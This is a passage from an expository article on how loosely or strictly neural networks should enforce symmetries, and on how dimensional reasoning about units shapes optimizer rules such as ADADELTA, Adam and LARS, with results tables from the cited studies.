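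*Certified World Models* (2026) used a simulation of motion around a centre to measure when a rotationally symmetric model loses its advantage over an ordinary one. The training data covered only part of the circle, and the test covered all of it. When the forces were the same in every direction, the symmetric model's errors on the unseen part were 68 to 320 times smaller. Its error grew smoothly as the researchers made the force stronger along one axis, and its advantage disappeared when the measured asymmetry reached between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the run. That threshold is fairly low, given that the ordinary model had to extrapolate.

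### Learning how far a symmetry holds

A network can also follow a symmetry loosely, rather than strictly or not at all. Huang and colleagues tested this on estimating the three-dimensional positions of 16 body joints from a flat image. A network that used the same two numbers in each symmetric layer for every joint had an average error of 42.6 millimetres. Giving each joint its own two numbers reduced the error to 39.9. Enforcing the skeleton's exact symmetries, which swap left and right limbs, gave 42.2, and using no symmetry gave 41.6. The lowest error came from loosening a symmetry that the skeleton does not actually have, a choice that would have been hard to guess in advance.

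Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, let the network learn how much symmetry to impose. Each layer of a rotationally symmetric network combines responses to many rotated versions of a pattern. In their version, each layer learns a range of angles to use, from zero to the full circle. They tested it on handwritten 6s turned to random angles, labeled 6 if within 90 degrees of upright and 9 otherwise. The fully symmetric network got 50% right, no better than guessing, and theirs got 100%.

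The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories:

| Network | Shifts only | All rotations | Learned range of rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.1% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| 13 layers | 91.2% | 90.6% | 92.0% |

Full rotational symmetry helped the small network, even though photographs are rarely upside down, but slightly hurt the larger one. A learned range worked best in both, though in the larger network it beat shifts alone by less than a percentage point. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) learns a separate range for each input, so a network could treat a 0 as fully symmetric and a 6 as only partly so. It performed about the same as Romero and Lohit's method when the inputs didn't differ much in how symmetric they were.

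Another approach is to add an unconstrained part to each symmetric layer and learn how much weight to give it. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) adjust this weight by comparing the data with transformed copies. They prove that the weight ends up no larger than a multiple of the distance between the data and a symmetrised version of them, so it goes to zero if the symmetry is exact. Their method reduced a symmetric network's squared error from 33.9 to 22.6 when predicting the motion of people running.

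They also classified three-dimensional shapes. When all the shapes stood upright, so that orientation carried information, accuracy rose from 68% to 90%. But adding an unconstrained part without the new rule already gave 89%, so most of the gain came from relaxing the symmetry rather than from the rule. Accuracy also rose from 68% to 80% when the shapes had random orientations, even though the symmetry was then exact. One proposed explanation is that training gets stuck because strict constraints leave it fewer routes to a good solution.

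If so, the extra freedom may be needed only during training. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, provide it by adding a fixed signal to the input, such as the same vector at every point of a shape. This gives the network something like the direction of up. They then shrink the signal to zero, so the finished network is exactly symmetric. Across five types of network, the method matched or improved on strict training, with little extra computation. But if the assumed symmetry is false, the finished network has the same error floor as any other invariant network.

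### Units in the training step

Unit reasoning can also be applied to training itself, even if the data have no units. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes each of a model's weights *x* by

$$\Delta x = -\eta\, g,$$

where the gradient *g* is the rate at which the training error changes with *x*. The multiplier $\eta$ is known as the *learning rate*, which here means a step size and not how fast errors fall as data grow.

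Suppose the training error is a pure number and *x* is in metres. The gradient is then in 1/metre and the step must be in metres, so the learning rate $\eta$ must be in square metres. If the gradient is 4 per metre and $\eta$ is 0.1, the step is 0.4 metres. In centimetres, the same gradient is 0.04 per centimetre, and if $\eta$ stays at 0.1, the step is only 0.004 centimetres, which is 10,000 times shorter. A learning rate that works well for one weight may therefore be useless for another on a different scale.

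Zeiler (2012), in *ADADELTA*, used this mismatch to derive a new rule. Newton's method already has the right units, because it divides the gradient by the second derivative, which is in units of 1/metre². But calculating second derivatives is too expensive for large networks. Zeiler rearranged Newton's formula to get

$$\frac{1}{\text{second derivative}} = \frac{\text{step}}{\text{gradient}}$$

in size, and estimated the right-hand side from recent training steps. The resulting rule is

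$$\Delta x_t = -\frac{\mathrm{RMS}[\Delta x]_{t-1}}{\mathrm{RMS}[g]_t}\; g_t,$$

where RMS is the root mean square over recent steps, with the latest ones counting most. The gradient's units cancel, which leaves metres, and there is no learning rate to choose.

The units don't entirely disappear, though. Before the first step there are no earlier steps to average, so the rule would never change the parameter. Zeiler therefore adds a small constant $\epsilon$ inside both square roots. In the numerator, $\epsilon$ would have to be in square metres, so it sets the scale of the first steps.

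In practice the choice of $\epsilon$ mattered much less than the choice of a learning rate. The table shows error rates on handwritten digits after six passes through the training data:

| Method | Settings tried | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 learning rates, 0.0001 to 1 | 2.26% | 58.10% |
| With momentum | same | 2.03% | 89.68% |
| ADAGRAD | same | 1.79% | 43.76% |
| ADADELTA | 12 combinations, $\epsilon$ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² | 1.83% | 2.59% |

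Momentum carries over part of the previous step, and ADAGRAD divides the gradient by the accumulated size of past gradients. With its best setting, ADAGRAD was slightly more accurate than ADADELTA, and momentum finished ahead after 50 passes. All the methods used the same training images, so ADADELTA reduced tuning rather than the amount of data needed. Dimensionless inputs, by contrast, can reduce the number of examples needed.

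Later rules use only part of the idea. Adam, which became much more popular than ADADELTA, divides an average of recent gradients by their typical size. The result has no units, so the learning rate must have the units of the weight. LARS, a method for training on large batches of examples, multiplies each layer's step by the size of its weights and divides by the size of its gradient. The step then has the units of the weight, and the learning rate is a pure number.

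Other rules adjust the learning rate to the width of a network, so that a training step changes each layer's output by a similar amount at every width. Researchers can then tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one, much as engineers test a model ship to predict how the full-size ship will behave. But width is a count and has no units, so dimensional analysis can't determine how the learning rate should depend on it. As with incomplete similarity, the exponents in these rules have to come from a theory of the network or from experiments.
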